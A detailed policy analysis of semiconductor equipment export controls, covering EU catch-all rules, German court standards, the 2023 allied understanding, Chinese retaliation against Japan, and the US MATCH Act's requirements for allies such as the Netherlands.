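Governments have used catch-all controls on goods at least as ordinary as the pump. In 2001 and 2002, a Dutch minister issued catch-all decisions that required licences to send rubber O-rings and several kinds of bearings to Pakistan, according to the charges in a Dutch district court's criminal judgment (Rechtbank Alkmaar, 2005). One decision covered 9,000 O-rings. The buyer was an institute with known links to the laboratories of A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. The court convicted a former employee of the main suspect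 over unlicensed exports of goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction. Some of the charges concerned listed goods, such as pressure gauges.

Before the American controls on chip factories, Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022) argued in *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation* that EU countries would need political will as much as new powers. They saw no legal bar to a government giving "public security" a wider meaning, though they called this a significant departure from past practice. But they were discussing Article 9, which is worded much more broadly than Article 4.

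### Why the definition is hard to stretch

Article 4 concerns what a particular item is for, and the general danger of advanced chips does not show what the pump is for. The O-ring case is a poor precedent because officials knew of a buyer linked to a nuclear weapons programme, which is the situation Article 4 was written for.

A wider reading would also create duties that its supporters may not want, because the inform trigger and the knowledge trigger in Article 4 refer to the same uses. If supplying an advanced chip factory counts as contributing to weapons of mass destruction, every exporter that knows what its customer makes already has to report the sale, even if the government has not notified it. Companies that relied on the government's earlier reading could have broken the law and might face criminal penalties. Even if a minister promised not to prosecute, a court would still have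 good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

Wolf and colleagues also argue that the EU regulation doesn't cover purely civilian goods, because a dual-use item must be capable of military use. The pump passes this test because it could move rocket propellant. A bracket that fits only one model of etching machine may not, unless making chips for weapons counts as a military use of the bracket. The Dutch list implies that it does, at least for specialised equipment. Changing the legal basis to Article 9 would not remove the problem, because the same requirement applies there.

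### What German courts have required

An exporter that receives a notice or is refused a licence can go to court. *Freedom of Exporting in Germany* (Hohmann, 2018) describes how the Administrative Court of Frankfurt has reviewed export decisions by BAFA and the economics ministry. Hohmann, an export lawyer who argues for stricter review, points out that the German constitution protects the freedom to export and that any restriction must be proportionate. The rulings concern refused licences, not notices under Article 4, but they show how much evidence a German court might demand.

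One chamber of the court has required concrete facts. In 1996 it ordered BAFA to license the export of handgun spare parts to Venezuela because nothing indicated a concrete danger. In a 2010 case about guns, it accepted that breaching the EU's common rules on arms exports could seriously harm foreign relations, but required factual evidence of a breach.

Another chamber has given the government more freedom. In 2015 it upheld the refusal of a licence to export protective vests for a police unit in Kazakhstan. It held that the government has broad discretion in judging such risks, and that a court may check only whether the facts are accurate and complete and the reasoning is plausible and consistent. In 2014 the same chamber had ruled against a company that wanted to sell textile cables to Iran. The company's technical expert thought nuclear use was practically impossible, but the court found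 that it could not be ruled out entirely. A higher court later overruled that decision, but the outcome stayed much the same for procedural reasons.

Under the stricter approach, BAFA would need evidence about the Shanghai factory and probably about the pump's place in it. The more lenient approach would help BAFA if it had credible intelligence that the factory supplies a missile programme, but much less if it claimed that all advanced chip production is a weapons use. In the Kazakhstan case the court deferred to the government's assessment of a risk, which is different from letting it decide what the law means. In the Iran case the court refused to narrow a list entry because the wording was clear. A court that reads the law so literally could also hold BAFA to the definition of military end use.

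An allied minister could more easily show that a restriction was proportionate if it covered one advanced Chinese factory rather than all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its October 2022 controls interfered with commercial trade no more than necessary. A minister who stopped all unlisted goods going to every such factory would need evidence for a similar claim. This would be harder still for the Dutch government, because Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that its approach to export controls is "surgical" and based on national security risks.

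### The limits of individual notices

If the Dutch minister sends a notice to one pump maker, its competitors can still sell to the same factory until they receive notices too. Japan's advisory committee complained about this kind of unfairness.

A company can also move production out of the government's reach. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis of Japan's 2019 decision to require individual licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. A pump maker with a factory in Malaysia could respond to a notice the same way.

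The number of notices would also be a serious problem. If China had 30 advanced factories and each bought unlisted goods from 100 EU companies, covering every pair of supplier and factory would take 3,000 notices, before counting new products or changes of supplier. In 2024, EU countries together issued 18,549 individual export licences and reported 487 refusals, according to the European Commission's annual report on the dual-use regulation, *Verslag van de Commissie aan het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2026). The number of staff working on these controls was about the same as in 2023.

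The extra work would be a bigger burden for the Netherlands, which grants only about 150 dual-use licences a year for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. If notices led to only 300 more applications a year, officials would have to decide about three times as many cases for these destinations as they now approve. Each notice would also need a file that could withstand a legal challenge.

Broader notices would reduce the number needed. The Dutch decisions on bearings for Pakistan covered a whole class of product, so one letter could presumably cover all pumps and valves for a named factory. A single notice to every exporter would reduce the number further, but the Dutch decree may not allow it, because the decree refers to a *beschikking*, which in Dutch administrative law is a decision on an individual case and not a general rule. The more a notice covers, the harder it is to base on evidence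 about a particular item, so a government that issues fewer, broader notices runs a greater risk of losing in court.

Individual notices work best when a single company makes a part and the government has evidence about the factory that ordered it. But a part with only one maker is usually specially designed for a particular machine, and the Dutch list already covers such parts for the lithography machines that matter most. The German optics for those machines are the main exception. Allied governments most need a catch-all control for ordinary pumps, valves and seals, which many companies in several countries make.

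## How allied governments have coordinated since 2019, and at what cost

Allied governments do not always use their powers, as the cases of Zeiss's optics and Dutch licences for spare parts suggest. Since 2019 the United States has used private requests, an unpublished understanding and exemptions from its own rules to try to change what its allies are willing to do.

### How the 2023 understanding came about

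American pressure first succeeded in 2019, when the Dutch government stopped ASML from sending one type of machine, the EUV scanner, to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+.

In 2021 a US government commission on AI, which CSIS quotes at length, proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a presumption of denial for licenses to export EUV and immersion lithography machines to China. The commission also wanted to make it harder for Chinese firms to repair or replace machines they already had, so US interest in restricting servicing predates the October 2022 controls.

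The United States consulted its allies about those controls but introduced them alone. According to CSIS, it wanted to act fast because Chinese companies were already buying equipment in anticipation, and it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to accept costs it refused to bear itself. In December 2022 it put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, which CSIS thinks helped win Dutch and Japanese support.

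The three governments reached their understanding in late January 2023 but published no text. Some officials avoided the word "deal" because they had not settled every detail. CSIS attributes the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation and points out that part of the result might never become public. The Dutch government could, for instance, start presuming denial for some license applications without announcing it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a government is keeping its promises.

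CSIS's sources confirmed two commitments, to prevent backfilling of American equipment and to restrict advanced lithography equipment. CSIS inferred from American policy and Dutch law that the understanding probably also covered lithography components and, more speculatively, some consulting services.

The published Dutch and Japanese rules treat Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories in China alike, though officials may distinguish between them when they decide on applications. CSIS had predicted that the allies would treat the two differently, as the United States does. The Dutch government also chose to use Article 9 rather than Article 4. CSIS had suggested that Washington kept stressing nuclear weapons and missiles partly to remind the Dutch that they could use Article 4.

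### What the understanding left out

In Senate testimony quoted by CSIS, Kevin Wolf named three omissions from allied controls: the work of Dutch and Japanese citizens at advanced fabs, supplies for Chinese toolmakers, and end-user controls like the Entity List, which no ally would adopt. In March 2025, CSIS still found no ally that had publicly imposed such end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip firms. Three months later, Taiwan added SMIC and Huawei to its own entity list.

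The omission of servicing may matter most for factories that already have their machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since 2023. Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). The contribution of Dutch and Japanese components is hard to determine because Chinese chipmakers must now buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, a rule that would have helped Naura whatever its foreign suppliers did.

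### Buying before the rules took effect

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced plans for export controls in March 2023, but Japan's did not take effect until 23 July and the Dutch ones until 1 September. Chinese companies therefore had months to buy equipment that they knew would soon need a licence.

China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up about 72 percent from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

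The timing fits stockpiling well, but the extra $2.1 billion is not a reliable measure of it. Comparing the same months removes seasonal swings, but the American controls of October 2022 fell between the two periods, so some buyers may have been replacing American machines they could no longer get. The totals also include tools for older factories, and some deliveries probably filled orders placed before the announcement. The figure could also miss some stockpiling, since two months of data can't capture everything companies stockpiled between March and September.

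Chinese demand for older equipment also helped sales hold up. Fortune (2023) reported in December that Japanese toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron, were seeing such interest. Buyers have also kept preparing for controls that don't exist yet. According to IO+, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new machines would now do less to stop those companies than it would have in 2023.

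### Moving production abroad

A control that applies only to exporters in one country gives them a reason to produce somewhere else. The best evidence is still the World Bank's February 2023 study of Japan's licence requirement for exports of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms avoided the requirement by producing at their South Korean subsidiaries.

Japan could not control the production that had moved abroad because it has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. CSIS concludes that allied controls on chip equipment could fail in the same way.

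The World Bank's finding is a warning mainly about goods that only a catch-all control would reach. The firms in that case made chemicals and already had subsidiaries in the customer's country. ASML could not avoid the Dutch controls by building scanners in China, because it would also need a licence to send the necessary technology there. A company that makes ordinary pumps could move production much more easily, because neither the pumps nor the know-how to make them is listed.

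CSIS also warns about sales through intermediaries, based on American experience with chips. Before October 2022, the United States blocked sales of its best chips to customers openly tied to the Chinese military, but commercial buyers in China could get the same chips freely, and shell companies bought them for the military. A catch-all control that applies only to military customers has the same weakness, which the Dutch and Japanese lists largely avoid because they apply to every buyer.

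### The exemptions of December 2024

In December 2024 the United States offered its allies a more formal incentive by exempting certain countries from the licence requirements created by a new rule. The rule added eight entries to the US control list, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out, and introduced the two foreign direct product rules for chip equipment.

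Suppose a Dutch company and a South Korean company make similar deposition tools, both covered by the rule, and a footnote 5 firm in China orders one from each. Under the rule, the South Korean company needs an American licence to ship from South Korea, while the Dutch company needs none to ship from the Netherlands and deals only with its own government. According to CSIS, the rule also restricted South Korean high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors use. South Korea might be exempted if it adopted controls equivalent to the American ones.

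The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) described the exemptions as given in return for expected new Japanese and Dutch controls. Both governments extended their control lists within six months, the Netherlands in April 2025 and Japan in May. The link is plausible but unconfirmed, because the Dutch minister presented her changes as a technical update.

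The list of exempt countries only loosely matches the countries with equivalent controls. As of December 2025 it included Germany, which had not publicly stopped Zeiss from supplying China. It also included Bulgaria and Estonia, neither of which Hogan Lovells names among the countries with national lists for emerging technologies. These exemptions look like rewards for being a trusted ally, but that status did not guarantee an exemption. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) includes Argentina, India and South Korea among the partner countries in the US Country Group A:5. Argentina and India do not appear in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, which reproduces the exemption list, and the rule applied to South Korean equipment.

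As of 2025, South Korea had not used its new power to control items outside the multilateral regimes, which suggests that the incentive had limited effect.

The exemptions also made a catch-all control less urgent for the allies. The Netherlands and Japan received exemptions while their end-use controls still required a link to weapons. Washington had in effect accepted list-based controls as enough to exempt their companies' exports.

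### What the toolmakers have at stake

Between 2020 and 2025 China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands, according to customs data in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. In 2025 China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue, or nearly €11 billion.

That dependence is now falling:

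| Company and measure | Earlier share from China | Later share from China |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, sales of machines | 47% (third quarter of 2024) | 42% (third quarter of 2025) |
| ASML, all sales | 33% (2025) | About 20% (forecast for 2026) |
| Tokyo Electron, revenue | 50% (second quarter of 2024) | 27% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Lam Research, revenue | 43% (third quarter of 2025) | 35% (third quarter of 2026) |

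The ASML machine sales figures come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*, and the forecast comes from Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). ASML had prepared investors for the decline in October 2025, when its chief executive said that Chinese demand would fall significantly from the very strong levels of 2024 and 2025 (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip 'signficantly' in 2026*, 2025).

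Five leading Japanese toolmakers sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.11 billion) of equipment to China in the year to March 2026. That was 12 percent less than the year before and their first decline, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). Sales fell nearly 20 percent at the three that make wafer-processing tools, but rose at Advantest, which makes test equipment, and Disco, which makes tools for chip assembly.

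Neither export controls nor a weak market can explain the whole decline. China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, according to industry figures in an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The article also cites estimates by the research company MIR that Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market for wafer-processing equipment rose from 10 percent in 2021 to 21 percent in 2025. In etching it reached 37 percent.

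ASML's finance chief cites this trend to argue against further controls, saying they would speed up China's development of competing machines. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, expects China to use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. The figures fit both accounts. Foreign controls gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy domestic equipment, but the Chinese government also requires them to do so. It wants them to buy about 70 percent of their equipment for older kinds of chips from domestic suppliers by 2027.

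American toolmakers also still sell to China, despite facing stricter rules. Lam's sales there were $2.89 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). China's share of Lam's revenue was well above the share ASML expects for the year. The companies sell different products, and strong demand elsewhere for ASML's EUV machines lowers China's share of its revenue. Still, the comparison weakens the argument that matching American controls would close China to allied toolmakers. Their losses would depend on how many machines and services the rules covered.

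Estimates of the cost of losing servicing vary widely. ASML's finance chief said a full ban would reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. On 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be nearly €5 billion. But ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The larger figure makes sense only if it includes lost upgrades or sales of new machines.

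### Chinese retaliation

China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, had warned in a newspaper interview that following the United States would have consequences and that China would not "just swallow this". China retaliated against the United States itself within a day of the American rule of December 2024. It banned exports of dual-use items to American military users and, in principle, all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

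China went further against Japan in 2026. On January 6 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military uses, or for any other use that helps raise Japan's military capability, effective the same day. *China's Strengthened Dual-Use Export Controls Toward Japan (January 2026)* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that the announcement has no list of items and depends entirely on end use and end user.

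China's control on exports that help raise Japan's military capability is close to the kind Washington would like its allies to adopt, but in one respect it is much less precise. The United States publishes technical thresholds for an advanced-node chip, while China has not defined what counts as helping to raise Japan's military capability. If a Chinese company sells magnets to a Japanese motor maker that supplies both car factories and a naval shipyard, it has to judge for itself whether the sale is legal. A cautious exporter will delay the sale or ask the authorities, which hurts the car factories too.

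The ban is a catch-all in the strict sense only if "dual-use item" covers goods outside China's own catalogue. Otherwise, it is an end-use control on listed goods. China also has a true catch-all in its 2020 export control law, which lets the government require licences for unlisted goods when a use might endanger China's national security or "national interests", according to CSIS.

In February and June 2026 the Chinese ministry named 80 Japanese organisations, including trading companies, universities and makers of materials and electronic components. It put half of them on a Control List, which bans exports of dual-use items to them, and the other half on a Watch List. Exporters to organisations on the Watch List need an individual licence, a risk assessment and a written pledge that the goods won't strengthen Japan's military. The ministry has no deadline for deciding on these licence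 applications.

The measures also apply outside China, although China condemns similar extraterritorial rules when the United States adopts them. A trading company in Osaka that imports a Chinese sensor and sells it to a Japanese firm on the Control List may break Chinese law, even if the sensor never leaves Japan. According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal briefings, violators could face fines of up to ten times the illegal turnover, or prosecution for smuggling.

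The Chinese ministry said it wanted the measures to curb Japan's "re-militarization" and nuclear ambitions, and Hamamoto declines to describe them as retaliation, so they should not all be attributed to Japan's chip controls. The Japanese government called them unacceptable and demanded their withdrawal. The case does show how much harm China could do if an ally blocked supplies to Chinese chip factories, and that the United States and its allies do not share that risk equally. While the new measures hit Japan, China had suspended some of its other export controls under an understanding with Washington.

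Dutch companies also risk punishment in China for complying with American rules. In April 2026 the Chinese government issued regulations against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). IO+ describes decrees that threaten heavy penalties for companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could be punished if it stopped servicing a Chinese factory because of an American rule. A refusal by the Dutch government to license a Dutch export is harder to call extraterritorial, so ASML has a reason to prefer Dutch controls to American ones.

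### Why alignment has been slow

Missing legal powers are a poor explanation for the delay in 2023. ASML believed that the Dutch parliament would have to pass new laws, but the government used a ministerial regulation instead, and Japan used an act from 1949. CSIS says that missing powers can't be the whole explanation, but leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or a lack of political will among the allies was to blame. Legal powers matter much more for unlisted pumps and for engineers who bring nothing with them, because Dutch law gives ministers no obvious way to control either without a link to weapons or a new measure under Article 9.

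What remains uncontrolled is consistent with commercial interest. Servicing earns money every year, and the Dutch government has been least open about how it handles servicing licences. But sales were probably not its only concern, because it restricted ASML's NXT:1980i in September 2024, when Chinese orders for the machine were booming. It accepted a substantial loss by doing so, though Washington was already restricting some of those sales.

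The allies also describe the danger differently. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and would not let it catch up. For that purpose, every advanced fab in China is a problem, whoever buys its chips. Dutch ministers have mostly justified their controls by the military uses of advanced chips. That rationale gives them less reason to target a factory with no known military customer, and makes stopping all its supplies look excessive. But Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, took a position close to the American one in early 2023, when he said that China must not get the most advanced chip and AI technologies.

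Doubts about American consistency have recently become more important. In 2022 the United States could point out that its own companies had given up sales first. Since then it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, and has suspended its affiliates rule during a trade truce. A Dutch minister can fairly ask why ASML should stop repairing old machines while China buys American AI chips. These doubts don't explain what happened in 2023, because most of the events behind them came later.

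European governments also object to American methods. In November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The ministry objected to Washington deciding for the Netherlands, which is consistent with the Dutch having tightened their own controls three times since 2023.

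A government may resist stricter controls because it fears losing sales, fears retaliation or sees the threat differently from the United States. These motives are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same policy, but the fall in ASML's sales to China may help. If China provides only a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2026, the Dutch government will have less to lose from stricter controls than it did a year earlier. If it still refuses to restrict servicing, lost sales will become a less convincing explanation and the other two motives will become more convincing.

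## The MATCH Act and the negotiated alternatives

The United States has mostly relied on requests and exemptions to bring allied controls closer to its own. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If an ally missed it, the US government would have to apply its own controls to that ally's exports.

Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner and Republican senator Pete Ricketts sponsor the bill. Its co-sponsors include John Moolenaar and Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement of the bill by the political group With Honor.

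### How the bill would work

The original version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), which the sponsors introduced in April. It has four steps, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

1. Within 60 days, officials from the Commerce and State departments list the equipment and the facilities to control.
2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask "allied supplier countries" to adopt matching controls. The term covers any friendly country that makes the listed equipment or its components, so it would probably include Germany because of Zeiss's optics.
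3. By day 150, officials either certify to Congress that all these countries have matched the controls or name those that haven't.
4. If they can't certify this, they must issue regulations that extend US controls to exports from the countries they named.

The equipment list would include every immersion lithography machine, whatever its overlay accuracy, and tools for cobalt deposition and cryogenic etching. Officials would add other equipment that no country of concern makes both in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's.

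The facilities include advanced-node fabs in China, as existing US rules define them. They also include any facility of Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker, even if the facility makes nothing advanced. Existing foreign-owned advanced fabs in China are exempt as long as they stay foreign-owned.

The bill gives officials two ways to carry out the last step. They can claim jurisdiction over the foreign machine itself, as the foreign direct product rule already does for some equipment, or they can restrict what foreign companies do with American components. Under the second option, they could let Cymer ship light sources to ASML only for scanners that are not going to China. ASML would have to give up the Chinese sale to keep its supply of light sources, and the United States would not have to claim jurisdiction over the scanner.

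The extended export controls apply only to countries that officials have named, but the servicing control has no such limit. If Japan matched the US controls and the Netherlands did not, Japanese engineers would also need US permission to repair machines in the listed facilities. The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include training, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance.

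Officials may lift the extended controls for exports from a country that later adopts matching controls, but must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country has materially weakened its own. The act would expire after five years.

### What changed between versions

On April 20, Baumgartner rewrote the bill for the House Foreign Affairs Committee as the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June he offered a similar text for the annual defence bill, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Negotiators from both chambers then worked out a compromise but have not published it, so the only details come from press reports. The fullest account is *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a technology news site that draws partly on Bloomberg.

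| | Original bill, April | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June | Reported compromise, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to list equipment and facilities | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days | Unpublished |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One extension of up to | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | Unpublished |
| Exports to listed facilities | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Unpublished |
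| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule from a ban to a requirement for US permission. The committee substitute had already moved in that direction in April. Its main clauses require a licence for servicing but set no standard for reviewing applications. But a later clause makes officials certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, which face a presumption of denial. The June text has the same ambiguity. If the compromise does too, the change may be smaller than it sounds.

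The US Commerce Department would decide whether ASML could keep repairing machines after the deadline, under either a policy of denial or an ordinary licence requirement. A policy of denial would leave the department almost no room to allow repairs, but an ordinary licence requirement would let it approve routine ones, perhaps as part of a deal with the Dutch government.

The substitute also covers fewer facilities. The original bill covered any facility that a listed company had ever owned, and any facility of a company that had a joint research agreement with a listed company. It did not require these facilities to be in China, so read literally, it covered the factories of a European company that had such an agreement with Huawei. The substitute dropped this clause and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, although it would still cover an advanced fab that either company runs in China.

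The substitute also uses the definition of an advanced-node chip in force in US regulations on January 1, 2026, while the original bill uses whatever definition the regulations contain at the time. Under the substitute, a later US rule could not change the chip thresholds that allies had to match.

The June text requires officials to consult allies when they draw up the lists. It also lets them certify to Congress confidentially that an ally has matched US restrictions. Confidentiality would suit an allied government that wanted to tighten its licensing without announcing it, but outsiders would know even less about whether allies were keeping their promises.

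### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act is not law as of December 5, 2026. Its sponsors want to pass it with two bills on AI chips as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three bills by July, and the three were to be added to the Senate's defence bill in an amendment, according to a news item reprinted in *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

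*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Leaders of the two chambers then agreed to include the three chip bills in the final text. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support.

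Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the package is very likely to become law in some form. The MATCH Act's place in it is less certain. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the chip bills, and in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure from the defence bill.

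If the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026, the original version's 150-day deadline would fall on May 19, 2027, and the substitute's 240-day deadline would fall on August 17. Allies would have less time than that to respond to the lists, because officials would first have to write them. Allies would have 90 days after the lists were due under the original bill, and 150 under the substitute.

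### What counts as matching

In every published version of the MATCH Act, an ally's control counts if it has "the same practical effect" as the American one, even if it does not copy American law. A Dutch list entry that applies to every destination would qualify if the government refused licences for China, so the Dutch principle of country neutrality is not an obstacle in itself.

Allied countries could meet the demands on equipment by adding entries to their control lists. The Dutch list covers immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm, so the Netherlands would have to add the less accurate ones. A list can also describe the specific components that the substitute directs officials to consider, including light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with an electric charge.

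An ally would also have to require a licence, with a presumption of denial, for every "applicable item" going to a listed facility. The term covers anything that is, or can be made, subject to US export rules. Even a foreign product qualifies if it contains a chip, because the definition includes a presumption that the chip was made with American technology.

The corrosion-resistant pump almost certainly qualifies if it has an electronic motor controller. No government would put ordinary pumps on a control list to stop these sales, so an ally would have to restrict them based on end use or end user.

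An end-use control on advanced chip production would not be enough either. If SMIC ordered the pump for a plant that makes 28 nm chips for cars, the bill would still require a licence because SMIC owns the plant. The bill would also require a licence for a pump for a Chinese toolmaker. Section 744.23 covers only listed items for toolmakers, so allies would have to control more than that section does to match the bill.

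### What Dutch and Japanese ministers could do in 150 days

| Demand | Dutch law | Japanese law |
|---|---|---|
| More equipment and specialised parts | New list entries; feasible | New entries in row 7; feasible |
| Presumption of denial | A change in licensing policy; feasible | A change in licensing policy; feasible |
| Ordinary items for listed facilities | An untested measure under Article 9 of the EU regulation | An amended cabinet order; legally possible, but a tight schedule |
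| Repair work without parts or technology | Probably needs new legislation | Probably needs new legislation |

The list entries are realistic. In 2023, Japan brought 23 types of equipment under control only 114 days after opening a public consultation. The first Dutch list took effect at least 154 days after its announcement in March 2023, but two months of that was notice for companies, which the 2024 amendment skipped.

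A presumption of denial needs no new law, and the Dutch government could probably reconcile it with its promise to judge each application on its merits, because a presumption still allows exceptions. The original bill's policy of denial would have been much harder to reconcile with that promise.

Controlling ordinary items bound for listed facilities would be the hardest part for the Netherlands. The Dutch minister would have to use Article 9 for something other than a list of products, which no Dutch minister has publicly tried. The measure would also have to name Chinese companies, or describe them closely enough to have the same effect, and survive a challenge on proportionality. A cautious government would want to consult companies and lawyers first, and 150 days leaves little time for that.

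Japan has a clearer legal route, because the cabinet could add a new condition to the Export Trade Control Order without amending the underlying act. But its last catch-all reform took effect about 18 months after the advisory committee's report. Japan has already banned exports to named Chinese companies under its sanctions over Ukraine, but a ban unrelated to Russia or weapons would be difficult to justify.

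Neither country has an obvious way to control an engineer's work when the engineer brings no parts and passes on no controlled technology. Passing a new act in 150 days would be unusually fast.

The phrase "same practical effect" may offer a way around this. Most repairs depend on parts, software or procedures that already need a Dutch licence. If the ministry refused nearly all such licences for the listed facilities, it could argue that it had stopped most servicing. American officials would have to decide whether that was enough. Under the substitute, they must consider how an ally administers its licences as well as what its laws say. The Dutch government would therefore have to show them its licensing decisions, which it has refused to discuss in public.

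### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that partial controls impose costs on American companies without denying China the equipment. The bill's preamble calls for a "level global playing field", and the substitute forbids officials to extend the deadline if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures that support part of this complaint, since American sales to restricted Chinese firms fell while allied sales rose.

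FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, emphasizes servicing most. It argues that lithography machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them, so ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. This argument is strong because, after years of stockpiling, servicing is the main thing the suppliers still control. China can't stockpile visits from ASML's engineers before a ban takes effect, as it can machines. But it could stockpile spare parts and train its own technicians, and a deadline announced five months ahead would encourage it to do both.

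Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that China's new immersion machines are not yet ready for production and that American and allied servicing is speeding up their progress. If so, the suppliers have leverage now that they will lose once the Chinese machines work.

But Chiu also argues that existing US export rules can already address servicing. One such rule in the published texts is General Prohibition 10, which bars people from servicing an item covered by US rules if they know that someone exported or moved it illegally. The Commerce Department also claims jurisdiction over some foreign tools but exempts those from the Netherlands and Japan. So the bill would mainly require the department to use powers it largely has. Supporters would answer that this is the bill's purpose, since the 2023 understanding produced equipment lists but no known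 agreement on servicing or on supplies for Chinese toolmakers.

### The objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to who would make the decisions under the bill. Prime minister Rob Jetten said on December 4 that the cabinet would write to Congress, as the lower house of the Dutch parliament had already done. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). He added that Europe should be able to decide its own economic future.

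The claim that it is "unnecessary" is the weaker part of this argument, because the existing Dutch rules do not cover the pump, the engineer who brings nothing, or immersion machines with an overlay above 2.40 nm. An American official who wants to stop all three has a reason to want broader rules.

The argument about who decides is stronger than it may look. In 2024, the Netherlands acted on its own to list older immersion machines, and so took back decisions that Washington had been making. The MATCH Act offers a similar bargain, but the Dutch government would keep the decision only as long as it decided the way Washington wanted. US officials could reimpose US controls if Dutch licensing became more lenient, so the Dutch government would be administering an American policy that its parliament could do little to change.

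Other European governments and the European Commission share some of these concerns. EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic expressed serious concerns about the bill on November 30, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament in November that he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that if the bill passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

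The request not to enforce might be more likely to succeed under the reported compromise than under the original bill. The published texts say that officials "shall" extend US controls to countries that don't match, so the administration could not ignore a failure to match. But if the compromise requires only an ordinary licence for servicing, the administration could grant the licences.

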